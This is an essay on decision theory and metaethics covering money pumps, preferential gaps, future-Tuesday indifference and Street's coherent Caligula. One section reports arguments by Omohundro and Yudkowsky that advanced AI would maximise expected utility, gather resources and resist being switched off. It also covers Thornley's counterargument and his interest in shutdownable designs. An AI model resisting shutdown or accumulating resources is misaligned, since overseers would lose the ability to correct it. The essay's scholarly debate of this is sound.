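Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the oldest version of the story, from 1955. A dean offers a new professor three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500, but prefers the money when the difference is $1,000. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, he has the full professorship again and has paid $60.

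The traveller can escape if she knows all three offers in advance and knows that refusing one ends the dealings. She reasons backwards from the last offer. If she held a Bangkok ticket, she would pay to swap it for Cardiff. Buying Bangkok would therefore leave her with Cardiff and three cents less, and she would rather keep Amsterdam. So she buys Amsterdam for a cent and stops, with a ticket she prefers to her original one.

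Losing to a dealer who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality, so a convincing pump has to work against someone with foresight. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found one in which the dealer repeats offers that the agent rejects. But it requires her to trust her own future rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by having the dealer ask for the money first:

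1. For one cent, the dealer will go away and she keeps Cardiff.
2. If she refuses, she can swap Cardiff for Bangkok at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she can swap Cardiff for Amsterdam at no charge.

If she reached the Amsterdam offer, she would accept it. Refusing Bangkok would therefore get her Amsterdam, but she prefers Bangkok, so she would accept Bangkok. Refusing to pay the cent would therefore get her Bangkok, but she prefers Cardiff less a cent, so she pays, although she could have kept Cardiff for nothing by refusing every offer. At each stage, the choice she would make ends the trading, so she never has to predict what she would do after a mistake. If her preferences stay the same when prices change slightly, a longer series of offers can cost her more than $1 million.

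She might object that paying the cent was sensible, since she knew she wouldn't keep Cardiff if she refused. Gustafsson agrees, but points out that only her own preferences stopped her from keeping it, and he criticizes those preferences rather than the payment.

She could also describe the outcomes more finely, as Maurice did. She could treat Cardiff after paying for a ticket that was already hers as a different outcome from Cardiff less a cent, and rank it below Bangkok. Gustafsson blocks this with a rule much like Broome's, under which two outcomes are the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having missed a chance to keep something for free, because the missed chance is a sunk cost. He admits that this restriction goes beyond a purely formal theory of decision. Money pumps therefore don't help a Humean with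 Broome's problem, because they work only once we have decided which differences a person may care about.

Coherent people can seem just as easy to exploit if the offers never end. Suppose a dealer keeps offering someone another dollar, but she must return all the money and pay a fee if she never stops accepting. She prefers more money to less, so it seems that she should accept every offer, but then she loses money. Gustafsson answers that a person with foresight would see this loss coming, so rationality can't require her to accept every offer. Wherever she stops, though, she passes up a dollar she could have had. He concludes that passing up a sure gain isn't always a sign of irrationality, though paying for what you could have kept for free is.

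### Sticking to a plan

To exploit someone for violating independence, a dealer also needs a gamble. In Allais's draw, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million (L₁) to an 11% chance of $1 million (L₂), but prefer $1 million for certain (L₄) to a 10% chance of $5 million and an 89% chance of $1 million (L₃).

Suppose a woman with these preferences owns a ticket that gives her L₂ if a coin lands heads and L₃ if it lands tails. She knows that after the toss, a dealer will offer to replace L₂ with L₁, or L₃ with L₄, for two cents. She would accept either offer. Before the toss, she works out her overall chances:

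| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If she will refuse to swap | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| If she will swap, for two cents | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The odds are identical, so the swaps would cost her two cents and gain her nothing. So before the toss she pays the dealer one cent to go away. But she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing to swap. Gustafsson, who adapted this pump from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, notes that Buchak accepts the principle behind the payment, namely that the same odds of better prizes make a better gamble. The pump should therefore work even against people who care about risk in the way Buchak defends.

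In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used a simpler set-up to argue against preferring Cardiff to Bangkok while preferring a gamble on Bangkok to the same gamble on Cardiff. If a person with these preferences holds the Bangkok gamble, she knows she would swap Bangkok for Cardiff if she won, so she would pay to stop anyone from offering her the swap.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that such people needn't pay. The woman with the Allais ticket can decide before the toss to refuse both swaps, and then refuse them. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a person who sticks to her plans like this, but argues that rationality doesn't require her to stick to them, because we judge an action by the situation in which someone takes it.

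If the woman still prefers to swap after the toss, she is acting against her own preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. If making the plan has changed her preference, she has avoided the problem by giving up the preferences that caused it, which is what she should do according to the argument. She may instead have come to value keeping to her plans, but he sees no reason to honour a plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone.

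These replies assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who judges a lottery as a whole has reason to deny this. The woman could say that L₂ is still part of the ticket she chose, and that the chance of tails was part of why she chose it. For her, ignoring tails after the toss is the same mistake as covering a column of Allais's table. The pump is a strong reason to accept independence for people who decide each question afresh, but a weak one for people who already thought that what might have happened matters. But if the woman follows McClennen's advice, she will refuse a swap that she would gladly make if she met the same two lotteries without the history.

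### A loss that preferences permit

For Sartre's student, let A now be joining the Free French with the warmer coat, A⁻ joining without it, and B staying with his mother. He prefers A to A⁻, and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. He starts with A and faces a small decision tree, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997:

- Keep A. He ends with A.
- Swap A for B. He then has another choice:
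  - Keep B. He ends with B.
  - Swap B for A⁻. He ends with A⁻.

He can swap A for B without acting against his preferences, because he doesn't prefer A to B. He can also swap B for A⁻. If he makes both swaps, he loses a coat that he could have kept. But unlike the traveller, the student doesn't have to either pay or act against a preference, because he can keep A, or swap once and stop.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) recommends a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once the student has given up A for B, he will refuse A⁻, which is worse than A. This policy never makes him act against a preference, provided that his preferences are transitive, he knows the offers in advance and he reasons backwards. For the policy to do so, he would have to turn down some option X and then reach a choice between Y, which the policy forbids because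 it is worse than X, and Z, which he likes even less than Y. But by transitivity Z is also worse than X, so he would have foreseen that everything he could get by going on was worse than X, and he would have taken X.

Gustafsson had already considered policies of this kind. When the student chooses between B and A⁻, he can no longer have A, so it is hard to see why A should still matter to him. Taking A⁻ isn't irrational at that point, and if he takes it, his mistake was to give up A. A cautious student should therefore keep A, since swapping might leave him worse off and can't get him anything he prefers. Gustafsson uses this caution to build a longer pump that forces a loss. The student has A, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when he accepts one:

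1. Pay one cent and keep A.
2. Pay two cents and keep A.
3. Swap A for B at no charge.
4. Swap A for B and pay one cent.

If the agent were offered B for a cent, he might or might not pay. To avoid the risk of paying for B, he would take it when it is free. But he has no preference between B and A less two cents, so he might also pay the two cents. To avoid that risk, he pays one cent immediately. If he had refused every offer, he would have kept A without paying anything.

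Thornley's policy also protects the student from this pump. After turning down B for free, the student won't pay a cent for it, and after refusing to pay one cent for A, he won't pay two. So he can safely refuse to pay. Gustafsson has to say that the student should guard against these choices even if he is certain he won't make them, because rationality would allow them. This is much less convincing than the case against the traveller, because the student has a policy that goes against none of his preferences and never loses him the coat. It doesn't matter whether rationality requires the policy, as long as rationality allows it.

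This dispute matters because Gustafsson's full arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his pumps against the traveller's circle and Allais's choices don't. He admits that his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. Someone who gives the prevention of deaths absolute priority would pay a fixed sum, such as $10, to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of a death. A dealer can therefore collect $10 for doing almost nothing, but she does get the slightly smaller risk of a death that she wanted. Gustafsson concedes that such payments may be justified if one outcome is infinitely worse than another.

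### The dispute over coherence theorems

In 2007 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro took these arguments further, arguing that a system must maximise expected utility to avoid wasting resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives his example of a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and will therefore spend a lot of money on taxis between them.

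Yudkowsky argued more generally that an agent whose choices don't fit any set of probabilities and utilities must be following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. He compared the supporting theorems to many spotlights shining on the same structure. It seems to follow that an advanced AI that won't waste what it values will maximise expected utility. Some writers then predict that it will gather resources and resist being switched off.

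Thornley checked the theorems these writers cite and found none that links failing to maximise expected utility with dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments concern beliefs and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps connect the axioms with losses only by adding disputed premises, so he doesn't count their conclusions as theorems.

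One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong and asked for a stronger case against completeness. Another offered as a counterexample a small theorem that if an agent names a price for moving between any two situations, and no round trip ever costs it money, then its preferences contain no cycle. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out only cycles, and the critic had already granted that naming a price for every pair assumes completeness. By the end, they disagreed only about whether earlier writers had misdescribed the mathematics.

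*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by the AI researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024), uses a model without dealers or trades. An agent moves from state to state in a world without chance, and only its final state has any value. Suppose the agent can go anywhere at each step but always stays where it is. Staying in Bangkok when it could reach Cardiff is optimal only if Bangkok is at least as good as Cardiff, and staying in Cardiff is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same reasoning applies to every pair of states, so the agent's behaviour is optimal only if all states are equally good.

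Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, and that it assumes the agent values only final states. If earlier steps could also carry rewards, any behaviour would be optimal for some rewards, as in Shah's construction. An agent can also fail to fit a utility function without losing anything. Suppose the student always takes A over A⁻, but keeps whichever of A and B he has when offered the other, and keeps A⁻ when B is the only alternative. These choices are all optimal only if A, A⁻ and B are equally valuable, which doesn't explain why he always takes A over A⁻. No useful utility function describes him, but he hasn't given up anything for something worse.

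### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

An agent might still do better without gaps, even if they never force a loss. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, had modelled an agent with gaps as a committee in which every member has a veto. Nobody can exploit such a committee, he argued, because it makes a change only if all of its members approve. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, withdraw this defence. They imagine that the two of them share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree:

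| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they have an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David. If both give up their vetoes in advance, they have an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David. Both gain because the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni, which both prefer, replaces mushroom. If the two situations aren't equally likely, they can use a random device to decide whose veto lapses, so that the chance of anchovy still doesn't change.

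Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit itself to complete ones. They also list weak points in the argument. The members may disagree about which offers are likely. The members in the model also ignore the future while trading but plan ahead when they make the agreement.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) shows how an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid such losses. The agent compares whole plans and discards any plan that is worse than another. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than some alternative at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty if it reasons backwards in the right way. John and David would both do better under a plan to accept both changes than under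 a plan to refuse both, so a committee that compares plans can accept the changes without ranking anchovy against mushroom.

Such an agent might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, a worry that Petersen calls trammelling. Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't decide between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that it preferred hay. Petersen proves that if agents don't know what options will turn up later, some gaps in their preferences will remain however many choices they face.

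A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent picks its plan. The objection has some force, since an agent carrying out a plan may look just like one with a complete ranking. But unlike an agent with a complete and strict ranking, it could have picked a different plan without acting against its preferences. The difference matters to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down.

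An agent with gaps in their preferences may still have to satisfy other requirements about risk. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss cases like the two crates that hold the painting and the family letters. They argue that the woman must prefer the left-hand crate, which has the extra dollar, because it gives her the same chances of prizes she prefers. But if she takes the right-hand crate, she will never open the crates and find that she would rather have had the left one's contents. So if she is irrational, it isn't because she has lost anything she could identify.

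### Who says it was a loss?

The traveller may never meet a dealer who knows her preferences. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't affect whether those preferences are rational. She is much less likely to change them, though, if she never meets such a dealer. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), says that possible losses will change an agent only if it notices the inconsistency, runs a realistic risk of losing enough to care about, wants to avoid the loss, and can alter its own preferences. Grace concludes that advanced AI systems face some pressure to become more coherent, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

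Grace expects an agent under this pressure to keep roughly the goals it had and pursue them more effectively. In an essay for AI Impacts, she describes a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. It will also waste less, as a company does when it stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans.

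Grace also asks why an incoherent agent should count its payments as a loss. The traveller ended up three cents poorer, but she liked each change that got her there, so she could infer that losing three cents was good. Conflicts like hers easily spread to other preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth one apple and also two apples. Grace argues that by following such chains of indifference, a person could equally justify becoming more coherent or less coherent.

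The natural reply is that the traveller prefers Cardiff to Cardiff less three cents, so she did lose. But that preference is also part of a circle:

Cardiff ≻ Cardiff less 3¢ ≻ Bangkok less 2¢ ≻ Amsterdam less 1¢ ≻ Cardiff

She can break the circle at any point, including by no longer caring about the money. She would then have wasted nothing, like the pizza customer who enjoyed keeping the waiter busy. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more coherent with time. Most of us would sooner change our minds about a city than stop caring about money, so we see the payments as a waste. But this depends on which of our preferences are firmest, which a money pump doesn't show.

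The threat of exploitation therefore can't lead people to any particular values. The woman with the Allais ticket can escape it by changing either of her two preferences. The student choosing between his mother and the war can escape it by ranking either one above the other. The cruel agent who wanted the stranger to die has preferences with no cycle or gap, so a dealer can't exploit him. If he pays a little to make the death more likely, he is buying something he prefers to the money.

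## Imagined agents who are coherent but have strange or cruel values

We know little about the cruel agent except how he ranks a stranger's recovery, illness and death. Philosophers have imagined people like him in more detail to see whether anything is still wrong with them when all their preferences are coherent.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) describes a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He makes this choice knowing that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that Tuesdays are only a convention of the calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone.

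His preferences at any one time can satisfy all four axioms if his utility function gives future Tuesday pains a utility of 0 and every other future pain a negative utility that matches its severity. He could still count as incoherent under Broome's rule about outcomes. If the day of the week can't justify a preference between two pains, he must be indifferent between agony on Tuesday and the same agony on Wednesday. But he prefers Tuesday's agony to a mild pain on Wednesday, and the mild pain to Wednesday's agony, so he violates transitivity. This argument works only if we have already decided that the day can't matter.

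Parfit calls the man irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and lists circular preferences as a separate fault. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. He sees nothing irrational in odd desires such as loving cold showers, hating the squeak of chalk, or wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel. He objects to concern that stops at an arbitrary line. He describes a donor who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home but won't help those a quarter of a mile further out. Parfit calls this pattern irrational too, although he says that caring about nobody else at all may be merely deplorable. The donor could therefore avoid the charge of irrationality by ceasing to care about his neighbours. A test for arbitrary lines can show that some strange values are irrational, but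 it doesn't obviously apply to someone who is cruel to everybody alike.

### A change at midnight, or none

In her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, the philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man. She thinks Parfit's description could fit two very different people.

One imagined agent's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and when Tuesday begins he is desperate to avoid it. His Monday self has to plan against his Tuesday self, who will try to undo the plan. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week, so our unease may be about what he does to that person. He is also easy to exploit. Suppose he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he pays a dollar to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he pays another dollar to switch back. He has the original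 operation again but is two dollars poorer, although his preferences were coherent on both days.

Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what they care about now, so the agony this man will want to escape on Tuesday gives him no reason on Monday to prevent it. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses a rival proposal from David Sobel, who also bases reasons on desires but holds that a reason you will have later is already a reason to prepare for it. Shemmer replies that Sobel has assumed what he needed to prove, and gives the example of a man who will one day lose his intellectual interests and live only to make money. It's hard to believe that he must start working towards that fortune today. If we accept Sobel's principle for agony but reject it for money, we seem to be relying, as Parfit does, on how bad agony is rather than on a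 general rule about later desires.

Street's other man, Indy, has the same attitudes all week. He feels pain on Tuesdays, but it doesn't trouble him, much as a Buddhist monk might detach himself from the pain of hot coals. He could calmly see the dentist every Tuesday without an anaesthetic and have no regrets on Wednesday. Perhaps some bizarre evolutionary history left him with this weekly cycle. Street finds him odd, but she doesn't think he is making a mistake.

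*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) objects that Indy is a poor test of indifference to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he would one day notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His experience of pain changes during the week, so his preferences may follow that change rather than the date. Chappell instead imagines a man whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts a pain because he believes it falls on a Tuesday. If this man mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain that day would be as agonising for him as on any other.

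Chappell then offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, a device that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering, and makes him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from it.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy really is indifferent to future Tuesdays, he chooses the intense suffering and no longer looks reasonable. Choosing the moderate suffering would show that he cares about how much he suffers and was never indifferent to Tuesdays.

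This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, who seemed sane mostly because he was calm. But Chappell hasn't found any conflict among the third man's preferences. The man knows what the machine will do to him and gives it no weight, and on the day itself he would still give it no weight if someone told him the date. Chappell's verdict rests on the conviction that a date can't make agony matter less. Street could say that the man has reason to choose the agony, but she would have to accept that this is true even though he will be screaming.

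### Preferring pain to be later, or over

Although nobody is indifferent to future Tuesdays, most people care about when their pains happen. Parfit discusses the common tendency to care more about the near future, and imagines a cruder version in which a man gives full weight to any pain in the next twelve months and half weight to any pain after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. Two months later, both dates fall within the next twelve months, so both pains get full weight and he wishes he had chosen the two weeks.

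In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz worked out when people who discount the future will avoid such reversals. In his model, the discount depends on how far away an event is from the present, and a person sticks to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate. Suppose she faces the same two ordeals, and a pain counts 10% less for every month of delay. Each week of the later ordeal counts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 times as much as a week of the earlier one, so the three weeks are equivalent to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 weeks at the earlier date, and she chooses the two weeks. The ordeals are always two months apart, so the ratio is always 0.81 and she never changes her mind. Strotz thought that someone who discounts at a changing rate can avoid abandoning her plans by restricting her later choices in advance or by making only plans that she expects to carry out.

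But consistency over time doesn't make a person sensible. Someone who discounts future pain at a constant 10% a month gives a pain ten years away about three millionths of the weight of the same pain now. She would accept an hour of agony in ten years to avoid about a hundredth of a second of it today, and she would never reverse that preference.

We also prefer our pains to be behind us. Parfit asks you to imagine waking in hospital, unable to remember whether you had a long operation yesterday or are about to have a short one. Most people hope they have already had the long one, and few think this irrational. Chappell's *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) criticises those who care more about the near future on the grounds that mere differences in timing can't have rational significance. Parfit's case makes that criticism difficult to defend, because if timing never matters, it shouldn't matter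 that the long operation is over.

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that this harmless-looking preference can cost us something. It seems unable to affect what we do, because nobody can move a pain into the past. But suppose that a patient also dislikes risk, and will always accept a small enough increase in the pain she expects if it narrows the gap between her good and bad outcomes. On Monday, she learns that she has an even chance of either of two courses of surgery. Afterwards she won't remember any operation she has had. The hospital offers her one pill on Monday and another on Wednesday:

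| | Early course | Late course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery on Tuesday | 4 hours | None |
| Surgery on Thursday | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Monday's pill changes Thursday's pain by | −29 minutes | +31 minutes |
| Wednesday's pill changes Thursday's pain by | +30 minutes | −30 minutes |
| Both pills together | +1 minute | +1 minute |

On Monday, the early course is the worse prospect, with five hours of pain against three. She takes Monday's pill because it halves the two-hour gap, though it adds one minute to the pain she expects. On Wednesday, she still doesn't know which course she is on, but the four hours of surgery either are over or will never happen, so she now hopes she is on the early course. She takes Wednesday's pill because it makes the late course better and the early course worse, without adding to the pain she expects. Together, the two pills give her an extra minute of pain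 on either course, with no benefit.

Foresight doesn't help her, because on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whether or not she takes the other one. Her Monday and Wednesday selves are like two people who would each rather refuse both pills than take both, but can't make a deal.

Dougherty considers four possible conclusions: rational people may fall into such traps, caution and this attitude to the past are reasonable separately but not together, the caution is irrational, or the attitude to the past is. He finds no decisive grounds for any of them. We can't use the axioms to choose among them either, because her preferences on each day can be coherent even though Monday's conflict with Wednesday's. For example, if each further minute of future pain is a little worse for her than the one before, she will want insurance simply by maximizing expected utility.

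Dougherty argues that the patient's shift in preferences can't be defended as an ordinary change of mind. Someone who is liberal at twenty and conservative at sixty need not be irrational, but she no longer endorses her old politics. The patient endorses both of her conflicting preferences throughout, since she already thinks on Monday that Wednesday's preference will be the right one to have on Wednesday.

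The same bias can also affect ordinary decisions. In Dougherty (2015), *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, a woman called Victoria treats five hours of past pain or pleasure as equivalent to one hour in the future. She has a free hour in which to sunbathe or mow the lawn. Sunbathing is worth 10 to her. A tidy lawn is worth 15, but the effort of mowing counts as −10, for a total of 5, so she sunbathes. An hour later, the pleasure of sunbathing is in the past and counts as only 2. If she had mowed, the effort would also be in the past and count as only −2, while the lawn would still be worth 15, for a total of 13. She now wishes she had mowed, although she has learned nothing new.

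Victoria could avoid this regret if she gave past and future pains equal weight. But a requirement that preferences agree over time would not give the results Parfit might hope for. The man who changes at midnight would violate it, but so would nearly everyone who has felt relieved after a painful dental appointment. Indy and Chappell's third man would satisfy it, because their attitudes to Tuesdays never change.

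### The coherent Caligula

The Tuesday man mostly harms himself. A more troubling example, from Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), is a Caligula who aims to make others suffer and whose other attitudes give him no reason to stop.

Street describes him as "ideally coherent", which is a much stronger condition than satisfying the four axioms. Hopster (2017) explains in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* that the condition covers all of an agent's judgements about what she has reason to do, taken together with the facts. Such a judgement is correct by her own standards if she would still make it after learning the relevant facts, removing every inconsistency and using her imagination.

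Hopster gives the example of Laura, who orders bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered, though she wants to be well informed about this. She may know it and believe that people shouldn't eat endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she orders. Or she may have grown up with parents who always ordered tuna, and may never have wondered whether there was anything wrong with it. In each case she may be mistaken by her own standards, yet her preferences between dinners could satisfy all four axioms.

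A real tyrant would probably fail this test. He might torture people because he wrongly believes they are plotting against him, or even though he also wants them to love him. Gibbard's Caligula has no false beliefs to correct and no other desire that his cruelty frustrates.

Street, a constructivist, thinks an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own evaluative standpoint. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition: a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. Caligula's judgement withstands this scrutiny, so on her view he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun.

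*Objectivity and Truth* (2010) summarises Street's replies to those who find this repugnant. She points out that real people are very unlikely to be ideally coherent. She also thinks Caligula's reasons would seem less incredible if we could imagine him in full and vivid detail. Finally, she says his reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him and are entitled to stop him.

The rarity of such people doesn't affect whether they would have reason to torture. Vivid detail also helps less here than it did with Indy, who seemed saner because his pain didn't distress him, whereas a vivid picture of Caligula has to include victims who are as distressed as anyone else would be. Street is more convincing when she says that we may stop him. A benevolent person has good reason to lock Caligula up whether or not Caligula has misjudged his own reasons, and someone who thinks he has misjudged them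 would also lock him up.

Street can't say that Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whom Hopster quotes, thinks our ordinary thinking supports Gibbard, who denies that Caligula has any reason to torture. Street suggests that we are confusing moral reasons with reasons overall. We could then truthfully say that torture is immoral but that Caligula has no reason to care. A commenter on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* points out that if torture is immoral whatever anyone's attitudes are, then some moral truths don't depend on attitudes, and Street had argued against truths of that kind.

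Hopster doubts that ordinary thinking is as strict as Bratman supposes. He cites experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues, in which people tended to say that one side must be mistaken when two members of their own culture disagreed about morality, but were less sure when one side came from a very different culture or another planet. Caligula's psychology is similarly alien. But people who hesitate to call an alien mistaken about morality need not accept that he has a reason to torture anyone.

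Hopster also suggests that we needn't count the most extreme characters as moral agents. Parfit had already objected to a similar move by theorists who say our reasons depend on what we would want if we were thinking clearly. These theorists could stipulate that nobody who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger is thinking clearly, but they would then have to decide which desires are irrational before they could say what clear thinking is. Similarly, we can refuse to call Caligula a moral agent, but on Street's theory he still has his reasons.

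### Being possible and having reasons

Two claims are easy to run together here. One is that an ideally coherent Caligula could exist. The other is that, if he did, he would have reason to torture people. Metaethical realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitudes to them, can accept that he is possible and deny that he has the reason:

| View | Could he exist? | Would he have reason to torture? |
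| --- | --- | --- |
| Kantian constructivism (Christine Korsgaard) | No | The question doesn't arise |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | Yes | Yes |
| Realism | Yes | No |

Realists think about values roughly as most of us think about beliefs. A conspiracy theorist's beliefs might be consistent and still false, because whether there was a conspiracy doesn't depend on what he believes. Similarly, if the badness of suffering doesn't depend on what Caligula wants, his attitudes can be coherent and still wrong. Realists therefore don't need to find a hidden inconsistency in Caligula to say he is mistaken, and the Tuesday man's coherence isn't a problem for Parfit's view.

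But realists then have to explain how we know that we are not the ones with coherent but mistaken values. Street presses this question with an evolutionary argument, which Guardo sets out. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. If that influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be close to the truth. Realists can say instead that our ancestors survived because they could perceive what was really valuable. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one is that parents who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not children are really worth caring about.

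Street compares the realist to someone who insists that she has won the lottery before hearing the result. The comparison assumes that every coherent set of values is about equally likely to be true. A realist can reject that assumption, since he thinks pain is far more likely to be bad than good. In a later book, *On What Matters*, Parfit replied that we couldn't show that a clock is right without assuming something about the time, and that this doesn't show that the clock is wrong. This reply lets realists stay confident that torture is wrong, but Caligula could also use it to stay confident that torture is worthwhile. Realists must simply say that he would be using it to defend a falsehood. Guardo objects that Street's argument relies on standards for choosing between scientific hypotheses. If reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint, as Street thinks they do, someone with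 unusual enough standards could coherently reject her argument.

None of this proves that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible. A short list of utilities was enough to show that the cruel agent satisfies the four axioms, but nobody has written down all of Caligula's judgements about reasons and checked them against one another. Gibbard and Street stipulate that these judgements cohere, but we can stipulate things that turn out to be impossible, such as a largest prime number. Korsgaard thinks a coherent Caligula is impossible too, because anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people.

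## Whether fully coherent agents would come to agree

Korsgaard is one of several philosophers who think that anyone who reasons well enough must hold certain values. In his much-discussed 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (not the Smith who wrote about headaches and deaths) tried to show this by arguing that any two people whose desires could withstand every rational criticism would want the same things. He has since withdrawn the argument, but he still defends a more limited agreement on other grounds.

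### More than the four axioms

According to Smith, a person has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of her would want her to do. He took most of his account of full rationality from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, lists its conditions: the person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding effective means and vividly imagining the options. Smith added looking for a systematic justification of one's desires, which means making them general and fitting them into a unified set. He modelled this on reflective equilibrium, the political philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting one's principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree.

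This ideal of systematic unity demands much more than the axioms. In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) describes someone who wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. This person can satisfy all four axioms, for instance by assigning a utility of 1 to each fruit he wants and 0 to each he doesn't. But his desires follow no general pattern, and they would be more unified if he wanted all the berries and neither citrus fruit. Hubin asks what mistake the person is making with his original desires. It is hard to name one, because a desire for oranges can't be false, whereas beliefs that fit together badly probably include some false ones.

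Unified desires can still be peculiar to one person. Smith thought that a desire someone just happened to start with was too arbitrary to give her a reason, so he added a requirement of convergence, on which people have reasons for action only if all possible fully rational agents would end up with the same desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why agreement among actual people isn't enough. Suppose everyone alive wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree only by luck, since a different population might have agreed on something else.

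Smith was optimistic in 1994 that reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires. Moral arguments often end in agreement, and he thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that anyone could discover by reflection. He added that argument had helped settle past disputes that seemed as deadlocked as today's.

### Tastes and ideals

Sobel begins by asking what the agents would have to agree on. Smith needs them to want the same things for themselves. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake agree in this sense, though they may well quarrel over it. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice, we want the same thing to happen, but we don't agree in Smith's sense, because you want the cake for yourself and I don't.

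No amount of information will make everybody prefer beer to wine, which looks like a counterexample to the claim that fully coherent agents would agree. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. Smith prefers beer, but he accepts that if he preferred wine, a good wine bar nearby would give him a reason to go there. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can therefore agree about what to drink in each situation, including those in which their tastes differ.

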